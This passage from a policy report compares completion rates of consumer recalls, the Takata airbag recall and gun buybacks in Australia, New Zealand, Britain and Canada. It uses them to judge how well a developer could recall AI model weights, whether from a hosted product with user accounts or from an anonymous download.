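The records suggest five main predictors of completion: a known owner, direct contact, an easy remedy, and the product's price and age. These predictors apply very differently to an AI product with user accounts than to a file of model weights that anyone can download anonymously.

| Predictor | AI product with user accounts | Anonymous download |
|---|---|---|
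| Known owner | Holds, because the provider has a list of accounts | Fails, because the developer doesn't know who has the file |
| Direct contact | Holds, by email or a message in the app | Fails, so the developer depends on public announcements |
| Easy remedy | Holds, and the provider can often act without the user | Holds in part, because deletion is quick but the holder must find every copy |
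| Price | Holds in part, because the provider can refund a subscription | Mostly fails, because there is usually no payment to refund |
| Age | Holds for old devices that no longer receive updates | Probably holds, because older files have passed through more hands |

User accounts solve much of the problem that manufacturers have in reaching the owners of old cars. If someone sells a phone and the buyer signs in, the provider has the new owner's details at once. The provider can also show a recall notice inside the product, where an active user will see it. Neither method reaches people who use the model through another company's app.

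A developer could imitate car registration by requiring people to give their names before downloading the weights. It would then have a list of the people who downloaded the file from it, some under false names, but not of anyone they passed it to. A carmaker that knew only the first buyer of each car would be in roughly the same position.

Accounts have an even greater advantage in ease of remedy. The recall rates above mostly depend on owners returning a product, fitting a part or driving to a dealer. GAO reports that car recalls done by software update have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. Deleting a file is also much easier than visiting a dealer, but the person who deletes it loses a working model and usually gets nothing in return. A developer that offered a safer version in exchange might do better, since recalls offering repair did well in the CPSC cases.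 The figures on delay suggest that the developer should have the new version ready when it announces the recall.

Price is the hardest predictor to apply to AI models. Owners of expensive products cooperate more with recalls, but they give up little, because they get a full refund, a replacement or a repair. Someone asked to delete a free model may value it highly and get nothing back. The CPSC records are no reason to expect that person to behave like the owner of a $10,000 vehicle.

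For an on-device model that has user accounts and needs the user to approve a fix, the closest comparisons are the 50% completion rate for household recalls with direct notice and the 84% rate for recent recalls of cars up to three years old. For a model downloaded anonymously, the closest is the 6% rate for recalls announced by press release. That rate could be too low for a model, because many of the uncorrected household products were probably already in landfill and deleting a file is easier than going to a shop. It could also be too high, because someone who holds a model has less personal reason to comply than the owner of a faulty heater. The developer would struggle to find out which, since people who delete a file have no reason to report it.

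## Counts from firearm buybacks

National gun buybacks differ from product recalls in that many owners want to keep what they have and the law forbids it. The governments of Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada banned guns that people had bought legally, offered to pay for them, and set a date after which keeping one would be a crime.

Governments usually know how many guns they collected, but they rarely know how many existed beforehand unless the law already required owners to register that type of gun.

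### Australia, 1996–97

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania with a semi-automatic rifle. Within two weeks the federal and state governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, to license owners and register guns nationwide, and to buy the banned guns at market value.

Reuter and Mouzos (2003) report that owners in Australia handed in 643,726 banned guns. A table in the same paper gives about 660,000, based on later government figures. Owners received roughly A$500 per gun.

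The share of banned guns that Australia's buyback collected is much less certain. Estimates run from 40% to 80%, because there was no national register and people disagreed about how many such guns existed. At 80%, Australians would have had about 800,000 banned guns and kept 160,000 of them, while at 40% they would have had 1.6 million and kept almost a million. Reuter and Mouzos conclude that the share was "perhaps three-quarters" but do not derive the figure.

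The number of guns of all types was also uncertain. Some estimates were as high as 11 million but had no known basis. A survey after the buyback suggested that about 2.5 million guns remained, which implies that there had been about 3.2 million and that the buyback removed a fifth of them. That fraction is compatible with the higher completion rates because most types of gun stayed legal.

| State | Guns collected | Guns collected per 100,000 people | Estimated share of banned guns |
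|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | 34,584 | 6,400 | about 90% |
| Victoria | 207,409 | 4,300 | about 76%, registered guns only |
| Queensland | 130,893 | 3,600 | perhaps 50% |
| New South Wales | 155,774 | 2,400 | perhaps 50% |

The 90% for Tasmania is the state police's own estimate, and the 50% figures come from Gun Control Australia, a campaign group. Reuter and Mouzos note that the gun lobby was more prominent in New South Wales and Queensland. That or the shock of the massacre in Tasmania could explain the gap, but the denominators are so weak that the differences between states may not be real.

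Victoria's figure is firmer because the state already had a register. The register listed 220,000 guns of the newly banned types, and owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns. A fifth of the surrendered guns had never been registered, so owners handed in about 168,000 registered guns, or 76% of those listed. (Reuter and Mouzos put the rate at about 70%, which is lower than their own figures imply.) Some of the other 52,000 registered guns may have been legal to keep, because farmers could have certain banned types for their work.

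The police did not know about the other 42,000 guns until their owners brought them in. So such owners do sometimes come forward, but nobody knows how many did not.

Ignorance of the law can't explain much of the shortfall. In a 1997 survey, more than 95% of Australians knew about the new laws, a level of awareness that few product recalls are likely to reach. About three-quarters of those who had owned an illegal gun when the laws came in said they no longer had one. This is close to the rate for registered guns in Victoria, but anyone who still had an illegal gun had an obvious reason to lie.

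Some guns that had been counted as gone also came back into use. Queensland's law at first allowed owners to take an "inoperable" gun off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and people in other states reassembled them, with no registration record to trace them by. Queensland later closed the loophole.

### New Zealand, 2019

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Between July and December, the police held 605 local collection events, where assessors priced each gun and a machine bent it in three places. Owners could also hand guns in at some shops or have an approved gunsmith permanently modify them to comply with the law.

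By 13 February 2020 the police had collected or modified 61,332 guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*. Police estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, which implies a completion rate of 26% to 112%. The lowest estimate must have been too low, since the rate can't exceed 100%, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 100%.

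The range is so wide because the police had no count of most banned guns. They started with an estimate of all the guns in the country, about 1.2 million, and guessed what share the ban covered. For rifles, they assumed 5% for the low estimate and 20% for the high one. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which reviewed the estimates for the police, had medium confidence in the total but low confidence in the share.

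The institute thought confidence would stay low even with a large investment in better data, partly because people could easily move a gun across the legal boundary by adding or removing parts. For instance, a large magazine could turn an ordinary semi-automatic into a military-style one. Counting the derivatives of an AI model would raise a similar problem, since someone has to decide how much retraining or merging makes a file a different model.

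The auditors concluded that they could not judge compliance with the new law.

#### The registered class

Military-style semi-automatics were the one exception. Their owners had needed a special permit, called an E endorsement, and the police had a record of each gun, 15,037 in all. The status of these guns as of 20 February 2020 was as follows.

| Status | Guns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in | 10,009 | 67% |
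| In process | 4,211 | 28% |
| Outstanding | 817 | 5% |

The auditors added the first two rows together and reported that 95% of the guns had been "collected or accounted for".

The 28% in process covers guns that dealers were selling back, guns awaiting a special valuation, and guns whose owners had applied for a new endorsement to keep them. Pest controllers, collectors, museums and people with heirlooms could apply. Some of these guns would later be crushed, but others would legally stay with their owners. By mid-February the police had approved 611 applications for an endorsement and refused 117, with 1,022 undecided. In the meantime, all applicants kept their guns but had to store them securely and not use them.

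Defiance explains at most part of the outstanding 5%. That figure also included guns that owners were legitimately keeping until a gunsmith could modify them, guns that were no longer illegal because the owner had surrendered a part, and guns that owners had promised to hand in but had not. Other entries were out of date or wrong.

The 95% figure is a good measure of the share of guns the police could account for, while 67% had left their owners' possession. The final share to leave would have been between the two, depending mostly on the endorsement decisions.

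Even this denominator was imperfect, because the police recorded between 13,175 and 15,037 guns in the class at different times. The lower figure can't be right if the police had traced 14,220 guns, but using it would have raised the share of guns handed in from 67% to 76%.

#### What the register changed

The contrast between the registered guns and the rest is the most useful result from any buyback, because both groups faced the same ban, deadline and payment system. Subtracting the registered guns from the national figures leaves about 51,000 guns collected or modified, against an estimated total of 42,000 to 225,000. The police had a list of the 817 registered guns they still had to follow up, but they could not say whether the number of other guns left was close to zero or above 170,000.

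Registration may have made people comply, since an owner who knows that the police have a record of the gun can expect a visit. The police also telephoned the holders of E endorsements directly. But the New Zealand figures can't prove that registration had this effect, because the completion rate for unregistered guns is unknown and could even have been higher. People who had gone through the extra checks for an E endorsement may also have been more law-abiding to begin with. The figures do show that without a register the government can't tell whether a buyback has worked.

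A developer that had published its weights for anonymous download would have no record of who held copies, just as the New Zealand police had no record of who held unregistered guns. The developer would also have no estimate of the total number of copies to start from.

### Britain, 1997–98

Britain had required a police certificate for handguns for decades before it banned them. The ban followed the murder of 16 children and a teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996. Owners had to surrender handguns above .22 calibre by 1 October 1997 and nearly all others by 1 March 1998. The government paid them about £95 million for guns, equipment and ammunition.

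In a comment published with Reuter and Mouzos's paper, Jim Leitzel reports that the government first estimated that there were about 200,000 legal handguns. Owners handed in 162,353, or 81% of that estimate, yet police forces generally believed that almost every licensed owner had complied.

The estimate of how many handguns people owned was too high. Certificates recorded how many guns a person was allowed to have, and some people had never bought all of theirs. Owners had destroyed, deactivated or sold abroad other guns without anyone updating the record, and the police had misclassified some long guns as handguns. The real completion rate was therefore above 81%, perhaps far above it. It could have been "nearly universal", as police forces believed, but they had not measured it.

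The British experience suggests that a list of users might lead an AI company to underestimate how well a recall worked. This would happen if the list included every account ever authorised to download the model, even those that never did. The more common worry about AI is that hidden copies go uncounted, which would make the recall rate look too high.

The three registered groups can be set side by side.

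| Group | Guns on record | Registered guns handed in | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 1996–97 | 220,000 | about 168,000 | 76% |
| Britain, 1997–98 | about 200,000 | 162,353 | at least 81% |
| New Zealand, by February 2020 | 15,037 | 10,009 | 67%, with 28% in process |

These rates are well above those for most household recalls and similar to those for newer cars. But the conditions were favourable: a mass murder had just happened, the state paid owners, the owners were on record, and nobody could legally keep the item without special permission.

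### Canada, 2020–26

Canada had most of these conditions too, but its scheme has gone much less smoothly. In May 2020, the government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15 rifle. Further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 expanded the list to more than 2,500 makes and models. An amnesty protecting existing owners from prosecution was due to end in April 2022, but the government kept extending it, and private owners could not apply for payment until 19 January 2026.

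Owners then had until 31 March to declare their guns. By that date 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Eight days before the deadline the total was just over 51,000, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026), so owners declared nearly a quarter of the guns in the final eight days.

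#### Why the budget is not a denominator

The government expected its money to cover 136,000 guns, as Bronskill (2026) explained for The Canadian Press. Press reports usually compared the declarations with that figure, which made the buyback look about half successful, although the figure was not a count of the guns people owned. If the government had budgeted for only 70,000 guns, the same declarations would have looked like a success rate of 96%.

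Businesses and individuals also shared a budget, which the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026) puts at C$248.6 million. When the scheme for individuals opened, the Government of Canada (2026) told owners that it would process declarations mainly in order of arrival, as far as funds allowed. A budget of this kind limits how many guns the government can buy, regardless of how many people have at home.

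In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026), Tracey Wilson of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, a gun owners' group, complains that the government's target kept changing, and lists figures of 136,000, 151,000 and 155,000. The gun-control group PolySeSouvient, in its *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), uses the lowest figure as a denominator and concludes that at least half of the banned guns in private hands were never declared. That may well be true, but the budget can't establish it.

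In 2021 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent financial watchdog, tried to estimate what a firearm buyback would cost. For *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program*, Giswold and Stanton (2021) obtained police data on 108,047 registered guns covered by the country's 2020 ban. The government estimated that owners had another 40,000 or so that they had not needed to register, for a total of about 150,000. It took records from 2012 and added 25% for market growth. A trade association surveyed gun importers and estimated a total of 518,000. Giswold and Stanton could not fully reconcile the two totals, which differ mainly in the number of unregistered guns.

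By June the number of guns that individuals had declared had risen slightly, to over 68,000.

| Comparison figure | Guns | Declared by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Registered guns, 2020 ban | 108,047 | 63% |
| Guns in the budget | 136,000 | 50% |
| Government estimate, 2020 ban | about 150,000 | 45% |
| Industry estimate, 2020 ban | about 518,000 | 13% |

These percentages only approximate completion rates. The declarations include models banned in 2024 and 2025, which the 2021 figures leave out, so the real shares are probably lower. But the 2021 figures may also include guns in shops, and some owners may have exported, deactivated or surrendered theirs without asking for money.

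Some of the declared guns in the top row were unregistered, so individuals declared fewer than 63% of the registered guns. Unless shops held a large part of the rest, owners did not declare tens of thousands of guns that were on a police list. A register and an offer of payment were not enough to match the results in Britain or Victoria.

#### Shops and individuals

In June, the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) reported a larger total of over 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed". This would look like a 95% completion rate when compared with the government's estimate of 150,000.

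Only about 12,000 of those guns were definitely gone, all from businesses in the first phase of the programme, in 2024–25. Businesses had claimed payment for another 61,900 in the second phase, and individuals had declared the remaining 68,000. People who declare a gun tell the government that they have it and want to be paid for it, but they keep it until someone collects it.

More than half of the total also came from businesses. Like unsold heaters in a warehouse, these guns are the easy part of the stock to recover, because a shop can't sell a banned gun and has a strong reason to accept payment for it. The combined total doesn't show how private owners responded.

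#### How litigation extended the amnesty

Owners who did not declare their guns were supposed to get rid of them by 30 October 2026 or risk prosecution and the loss of their gun licence. But in March 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government then extended the amnesty until 90 days after the court's decision, which the government expects in 2027. PolySeSouvient counts this as the fourth extension.

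The extension let owners keep undeclared guns without fear of prosecution, and they may be able to keep them for good if the court overturns the ban. They gave up the chance of payment, because the government did not reopen the declaration period, but an owner who valued the gun more than the payment had little reason to give it up before the ruling. As a result, nobody will know until at least 2027 how many Canadians comply when the threat of prosecution is real.

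An AI company or its users could also challenge a recall order in court. A judge could keep a hosted model offline while the case continued. If a judge suspended an order to recall downloaded weights, people would have months to copy the file.

PolySeSouvient says that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan also kept the programme from operating there, leaving about 8,600 declared guns uncollected. Owners in those provinces had also declared relatively few guns. The table compares the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) with each province's share of the registered guns in Giswold and Stanton's report.

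| Province | Share of registered guns, 2021 | Share of declared guns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 41% | 41% |
| Alberta | 20% | 11% |
| British Columbia | 18% | 23% |
| Quebec | 8% | 14% |
| Saskatchewan | 4% | 2% |

Quebec had about three times as many declarations per registered gun as Alberta. Provinces may differ in how many unregistered guns they have, so this does not prove a difference in compliance. But it is consistent with people being less willing to cooperate when their provincial government opposes the scheme.

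#### How many guns the government has collected

The government expected to complete the programme by October 2026, but it had not finished by December and has not published a total. According to Rebel News' *No appeal if Ottawa cuts your gun buyback payment, Public Safety admits*, the government told Parliament on 4 December that it had extended the deadline for owners who ship their guns, and that a report would come only after operations end. It gave no date for the report. PolySeSouvient wrote in late November that the number of guns recovered was still unknown.

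Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) gives the only published percentage and reports, citing official records, that owners surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns. Owners surrendered about 56,000 guns if the 41% is of the 136,000 in the budget, or about 61,500 if it is of the government's old estimate of 150,000. It can't be 41% of the industry's figure of 518,000 unless the count includes far more than individuals' guns, because that would be 212,000, three times what individuals declared.

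Payments offer a rough check on the number of guns collected. An official disclosure lists C$58.4 million paid to individuals over an unstated period, according to Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. The budget implies an average of about C$1,830 per gun, and Giswold and Stanton's market prices imply about C$1,500. At those prices, the money would have bought 32,000 to 39,000 guns. Further payments may have followed, so the final number could be much higher, but it is unlikely to exceed the 68,000 declared.

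### The United States

The United States has never tried a national buyback of this kind. Its 1994 assault weapons ban applied only to new acquisitions, so it withdrew the weapons from supply without recalling those people already owned. Leitzel also notes that the US constitution would presumably require the government to compensate owners if it banned existing guns.

In 2013, New York and Connecticut tightened their bans on assault weapons but let people keep the ones they already had if they registered them. Neither state had a complete list of these guns beforehand, so no one could tell from the number of registrations what share of owners had obeyed.

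The federal ban on bump stocks is a closer parallel to a recall of model weights. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A rule issued in December 2018 required owners to destroy their bump stocks or surrender them to the federal firearms agency by March 2019, without compensation. Owners could comply by destroying the device themselves without telling anyone, so counts of surrendered devices are a poor measure of compliance. A developer recalling model weights would likewise be unable to count the people who deleted their copies without reporting it. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024.

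American cities and charities have run many voluntary buybacks, but these collect only a tiny share of the guns in circulation. Reuter and Mouzos calculate that US$100,000 would buy 2,000 guns at a typical price of $50. That is about 1% of the guns in a city of 250,000 people with the average American rate of gun ownership. A programme around Pittsburgh collected 7,184 guns in eight years.

### Whether buybacks collect the wrong guns

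Critics argue that buybacks collect guns that were unlikely to hurt anyone. Reuter and Mouzos largely agree about Australia, and in their paper's subtitle they call the scheme a massive buyback of low-risk guns. This might happen for several reasons, which do not apply equally everywhere.

People may hand in only the guns they no longer want, which seems to be common in American cities. Reuter and Mouzos cite research by Kennedy, Braga and Piehl, who found that the pistols young offenders prefer hardly appeared among the guns collected, many of which took unusual or obsolete ammunition. A fixed price encourages this, because $50 is a much better offer for a broken rifle than for a new pistol.

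New Zealand got very different results by banning particular types and paying according to condition. Its assessors rated 58% of the guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor. Nearly two-thirds were centrefire semi-automatics, the main target of the ban. Owners were clearly giving up working guns that were worth money.

Even a working gun may be a type that criminals seldom use. In Victoria, the only Australian state with a breakdown by type, nearly half of the surrendered guns were low-powered rimfire rifles and almost all the others were shotguns. From mid-1992 to mid-1999, the types that Australia banned accounted for about 10% of homicides, excluding the Port Arthur massacre, so removing all of them could not have reduced the murder rate by much.

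But the purpose of the Australian ban was to prevent mass shootings. Four of the six years before the year of Port Arthur had at least one, and the five years after the buyback had none. If the chance of a year with such a shooting had stayed at two in three, the probability of five clear years would have been (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. (In another comment on the paper, Anne Piehl gives 13.5%, but that is (2/3)⁵, apparently by mistake.) The five clear years are therefore better evidence for the scheme than the comment suggests. The evidence is still weak, because such shootings are rare, the baseline is only six years, and Australia introduced stricter licensing and storage rules at the same time.

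The objection is strongest where it concerns gun owners. Of 117 gun homicides in Australia between mid-1997 and mid-1999, only 11 involved a registered gun and a licensed owner. The people most likely to shoot someone were mostly outside the licensing and registration system, so they were presumably less likely to sell their guns to the state.

Britain is a harder test, because most of its gun crime, excluding airgun offences, involved handguns. Licensed owners surrendered nearly all of theirs. Gun crime fell just after Dunblane, but by 2001 it was back near its 1993 record. Leitzel warns that the figures are unreliable, since some recorded "handguns" were probably imitations and surveys of victims showed crime in general falling steeply. Even so, the recall did not produce a lasting fall in recorded gun crime, probably because offenders were using guns that had never been licensed.

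Collecting guns from careful owners can still keep them from criminals, whose guns often begin as legal ones, because a surrendered gun cannot be stolen or sold on. In South Australia, reported thefts of the most tightly restricted class of guns fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than 10 two years later, although owners may have stopped reporting the theft of guns they were not supposed to have. In Canada, where opponents of the ban often blame smuggling, most of the crime guns that police traced to a known source in 2023 and 2024 came from within the country, according to Global News' *Most traced crime guns sourced within Canada, RCMP reports say*. That finding does not show how many were of the banned types, and the government told Parliament that the national police's tracing centre does not collect data on assault-style firearms.

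A ban can also miss the most dangerous item. The SKS rifle is still legal in Canada, though PolySeSouvient says it is the model most often used in recent mass shootings and killings of police officers there. Australians who gave up a banned gun could buy a permitted one. Imports of rifles and shotguns rose from about 66,000 in 1994–95 to 118,000 in 1996–97. If the whole increase went to replacing surrendered guns, owners replaced about 8% of them.

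The argument about theft does not apply well to model weights, because a criminal doesn't need to steal a careful user's copy if another copy is still online.

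## Comparisons of amnesties and enforcement rules

Gun buybacks combine a ban, a payment, a deadline and the threat of prosecution, so the number of guns handed in doesn't show which of these made owners comply. Comparing places or periods where the item was the same but one rule differed can help separate their effects. The best-documented example is the recall of cars with airbags made by Takata, whose inflators can explode too forcefully and spray metal at the people inside.

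### Takata airbags in Australia

Carmakers began recalling these cars voluntarily in Australia in 2009. In February 2018 the federal government announced a compulsory recall. Makers that had not yet acted had to start from 1 July, and all makers had to account for every affected vehicle by 31 December 2020. The table uses monthly figures from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which oversaw the recall.

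| Half-year | Vehicles repaired per month | Share of all affected vehicles repaired by the end |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2017 | 21,000 | 11% |
| July–December 2017 | 100,000 | 31% |
| January–June 2018 | 58,000 | 42% |
| July–December 2018 | 100,000 | 62% |
| January–June 2019 | 65,000 | 75% |
| July–December 2019 | 52,000 | 85% |
| January–June 2020 | 15,000 | 88% |
| July–December 2020 | 9,000 | 89% |

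Repairs surged before the government acted, with about 129,000 in August 2017 and about 134,000 in September, the two busiest months. A faulty airbag had killed someone in Sydney that July, and the publicity may have alarmed owners. Makers had completed 55% of the vehicle repairs made by the end of 2018 by the end of that February, although a release by ACCC (2019) says that more than 70% of the airbags had been replaced since February 2018.

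But the surge was fading by then. Monthly repairs had dropped to 40,000 in February 2018, and they rose again after the announcement, to an average of 104,000 between August and December.

Part of this recovery came from ten brands that began recalling cars only when the compulsory recall took effect. They accounted for about 720,000 affected vehicles, or 24% of the total. By mid-2019, three of them (Holden, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz) had replaced about 317,000 airbags, based on the rates in GoAuto's *Victoria, Mercedes-Benz off pace in Takata recall* (2019). Some of these makers might have started anyway, but their recalls are the clearest effect of the compulsory recall. The figures don't show whether it also made owners of other brands respond faster.

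### Refusing to register unrepaired cars

Australian states added a use-linked sanction, which stops the owner from using an unrepaired item. They could refuse to register a car until its owner had the airbag replaced. At the end of June 2019, completion rates across the states and territories ranged from 80.2% in Victoria to 87.8% in Queensland. GoAuto attributed Victoria's low rate partly to it being the only state or territory that had not changed its law to allow the sanction.

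The sanction may have helped, but there is reason to doubt that it explains the whole gap. Early in 2019 the ACCC described the sanctions as aimed at "alpha" airbags, the most dangerous type. Only about 1,100 of the 188,000 airbags outstanding in Victoria were alphas. If other states were still enforcing the sanction only for alphas in June, the sanction can't directly account for a gap that consisted almost entirely of other airbags.

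New South Wales also had the sanction and was not far ahead of Victoria. It had about 189,000 airbags outstanding, which implies a completion rate of roughly 83%, based on the state's final total of replaceable airbags. The same method gives 80.5% for Victoria, close to the published rate. However, New South Wales had announced its sanction only that February.

Finally, Queensland may have been ahead before any state introduced the sanction. A better test would compare each state's rate before and after its law changed.

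By February 2021 the gap had almost closed. Makers had replaced 93.4% of all affected airbags in Victoria and 93.7% in Queensland. By then the ACCC described registration sanctions as applying in the states and territories and named no exception, so Victoria may have introduced them. It is also possible that Victorians were slower and would have caught up without sanctions.

The national figures are some evidence that the sanction worked. In the first half of 2019, makers repaired about 42% of the 912,000 vehicles outstanding at the start of the year. In the second half, they repaired 58% of the 536,000 still outstanding. The share rose even though the most willing owners would be expected to come in first. The rise may also have had other causes, because makers were calling cars in by stages, so some of the later owners had only just received their first notice, and the final deadline was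 getting closer.

### What the 99.9% contained

The ACCC announced that makers had "successfully recalled 99.9 per cent" of the vehicles. About 312,000 of those still had the old airbags, and the ACCC classed them as "deemed compliant".

| Status in early 2021 | Vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 2,746,043 | 89.7% |
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 | 3.9% |
| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 | 3.1% |
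| Owner did not respond | 58,198 | 1.9% |
| Maker could not contact the owner | 40,741 | 1.3% |
| Outstanding | 1,834 | 0.1% |

The completion rate was therefore 89.7%, and the share accounted for was 99.9%. Excluding vehicles that were written off, stolen or long unregistered, roughly as US regulators do, would raise the completion rate to 96.5%. Any of these figures would be excellent for a car recall.

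About 101,000 vehicles in the last three rows might still have been on the road with a dangerous airbag. The ACCC thought many of them were not and that registration sanctions would catch the rest. It was also working with the states to stop anyone from re-registering an old car without proof of repair.

Much of the final drop in outstanding vehicles came from reclassification. At the end of 2019, 256,670 vehicles were outstanding and makers had classed 206,840 as unrepairable, according to ACCC (2020). Fourteen months later, almost none were outstanding. Makers had repaired another 152,000, but the number classed as needing no repair had also grown by 105,000. That increase is close to the number of owners who never replied or could not be found, a group not mentioned in the earlier definition of "unrepairable".

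The ACCC's comparison of makers lists BMW, Toyota and several others at 100% "rectified", but the brands' totals add up to about 3.06 million vehicles, so "rectified" must include the cars that makers wrote off or gave up on.

The duty to account for every vehicle was still useful. A maker could count an unresponsive owner's car as compliant only after repeatedly trying to contact the owner through different channels, which gave it a reason to keep trying. The ACCC also learned why most of the remaining vehicles hadn't been repaired, which is information few recall records include. Makers still had to replace the airbag if one of these owners came forward after the deadline.

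### The American recall

The United States had no national registration sanction for these cars. By March 2018, carmakers there had repaired about 21 million of 50 million faulty inflators, or 42% (Claims Journal, 2018), while carmakers in Australia had repaired 36% of the vehicles on their final list. By December 2020, the American completion rate was 79%, according to the recall's independent monitor (Buretta, 2020, *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*), and Australia had repaired 89%.

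The true difference may be larger, because the American count includes inflators "otherwise accounted for" and leaves out the newest recalls. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) puts the total at about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75%, but the 67 million includes about 6 million whose recall had not yet begun.

Comparing Australia with the United States can't isolate the effect of the sanction. American carmakers were also under federal orders with deadlines, but they had far more cars to repair, and the two fleets may have differed in age. Australia had both the sanction and the duty to account for every vehicle, so even a fair comparison would only show their combined effect.

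The American recall does show how much makers can achieve without threatening owners. Buretta estimates that these recalls would have stalled at about 60% without the extra outreach that makers adopted. By that stage, registration records had the wrong contact details for about half of the unrepaired cars. Several changes seem to have helped:

- **Better addresses.** Insurers have a billing relationship with the driver and need to know where the car is. Each round of letters based on one insurer's records led to repairs on 13% to 20% of the cars, compared with less than 2% for letters based on registration records.
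- **A more trusted sender.** Where state motor-vehicle departments sent letters under their own logo, repairs roughly tripled compared with what the monitor expected. The effect of such mailings typically lasts about four weeks.
- **Repairs at home.** In two door-to-door campaigns for the same maker, the completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in the one that offered repairs on the spot.

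None of these comparisons was a randomised experiment. People an insurer can match to a car may be easier to persuade, and carmakers often used several methods at once.

More than 4.8 million vehicles still had the old Takata airbag inflators 12 years after the recall began, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* (2026). That is up to 12% of those recalled.

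### How penalties and deadlines change the owner's choice

An owner who gives an item up gets any payment on offer, less the trouble of handing it in. An owner who keeps it gets to use it and perhaps receives a later payment, less the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

The expected penalty for keeping a gun illegally can be small. Reuter and Mouzos cite a study of 284 people convicted in New South Wales, mainly for having a gun without a licence. The maximum sentence was two years, but only 11 went to prison and most paid a fine, which averaged A$439. If an owner thinks there is a 5% chance of such a fine, the expected cost is about A$22. Confiscation and a criminal record add to it, but many owners value their guns at far more.

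Refusing registration works differently because owners have to renew it, so the state notices a missing repair without having to search for it. An owner who hasn't had the repair done then loses the legal use of the whole car. This sanction works well for airbags, but the repair is free and the owner keeps the car. It might do much less when complying means losing the item for good.

A deadline motivates owners only if they believe it is final. Suppose an owner would accept A$1,000 for a gun. If the owner expects no later offer, missing the deadline costs the full A$1,000. If the owner sees an 80% chance of another scheme at the same price, the expected cost of waiting is only A$200, and the owner can use the gun for another year. If the owner sees the same chance of a scheme paying A$1,500, waiting is worth A$1,200 on average, which is more than the current offer. Repeatedly extending an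 amnesty, as Canada has done, has a similar effect.

Reuter and Mouzos add that repeated buybacks may encourage people to acquire guns, because the buyback price acts as a guaranteed minimum.

### Amnesties in Australia after 1997

After the 1996–97 buyback, Australian states held a series of amnesties for people who had neither registered nor surrendered their guns. New South Wales ran one for four months in 2001 and did not pay for surrendered guns. People surrendered 5,772 guns and registered 72,000, so most apparently preferred to keep their guns legally.

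That amnesty recovered about 7% of the guns that owners brought forward. But it gave the police a record of the other 93%, so they could trace or recall those guns later.

#### The 2017 amnesty

Australia held a national amnesty from July to September 2017. People brought forward 57,324 guns, according to the National Firearms and Weapons Policy Working Group's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* (2017). Owners registered 33,044 of these and sold 4,106 through dealers, and the authorities destroyed the other 20,174. Australia's criminal intelligence agency estimated at the time that the country had more than 260,000 illicit guns, so the amnesty destroyed at most 8% of them.

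States set different rules, and their results differed enormously.

| State | Guns handed in | Through dealers | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 24,831 | 68% | 59% |
| Queensland | 16,375 | 76% | 79% |
| Victoria | 9,175 | 79% | 50% |
| South Australia | 2,825 | 18% | 12% |
| Tasmania | 1,830 | 5% | 4% |
| Western Australia | 1,242 | 0% | 13% |

South Australia let people register a gun only if they already had a licence or the gun was an heirloom or historically significant, which may explain its low share of guns registered. But Tasmania let anyone with a suitable licence register a gun, and almost everyone there still gave theirs up.

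Where people could hand guns in may have mattered more. Western Australia accepted them only at police stations, while Queensland, with about twice the population, steered people towards gun dealers and collected 13 times as many guns. People with illegal guns may be reluctant to go to a police station, or Queensland may have had more unregistered guns whose owners wanted to keep them.

In a voluntary survey of 743 participants, 53% gave the chance to register as a reason for coming forward, and only 11% gave avoiding a criminal charge. Most respondents were from New South Wales and Queensland, where registration was common, so the survey probably overstates the appeal of registration elsewhere.

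The amnesty protected people only while they were handing a gun in. If police found an unregistered gun during an unrelated search, they could still prosecute. This gave owners less reason to wait than Canada's amnesty does, since Canada's protects people who keep their guns at home.

#### Fixed and permanent windows

Australia made its amnesty permanent in July 2021. Over the next three years, people surrendered 40,936 firearms and other weapons, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Permanent national firearms amnesty*. That is about 1,100 a month, compared with 19,000 a month in 2017. In New South Wales, people surrendered about 11,600 guns in 31 months under the permanent amnesty, according to NSW Police's *Firearms Registry Performance and Data Report January 2024* (2024). That is less than half of what the state collected in three months of 2017.

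The short window's deadline and national advertising campaign probably both helped. But it also came first and would have removed many of the guns whose owners were willing to cooperate, so the monthly rates exaggerate the advantage of a deadline.

A permanent amnesty can reach people whom a short one misses. In the 2017 survey, 47% of respondents had inherited the gun or found it in a dead person's estate, and 32% had had it for less than a year. Someone who finds a gun just after a short amnesty ends has no safe way to hand it in. One participant in Victoria had kept four military rifles since the 1980s, missed the 1996–97 buyback and had been waiting for another chance to hand them in.

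A government can combine the two designs by accepting surrendered items without prosecution at any time and offering payment or registration only for a short period.

#### Anonymity

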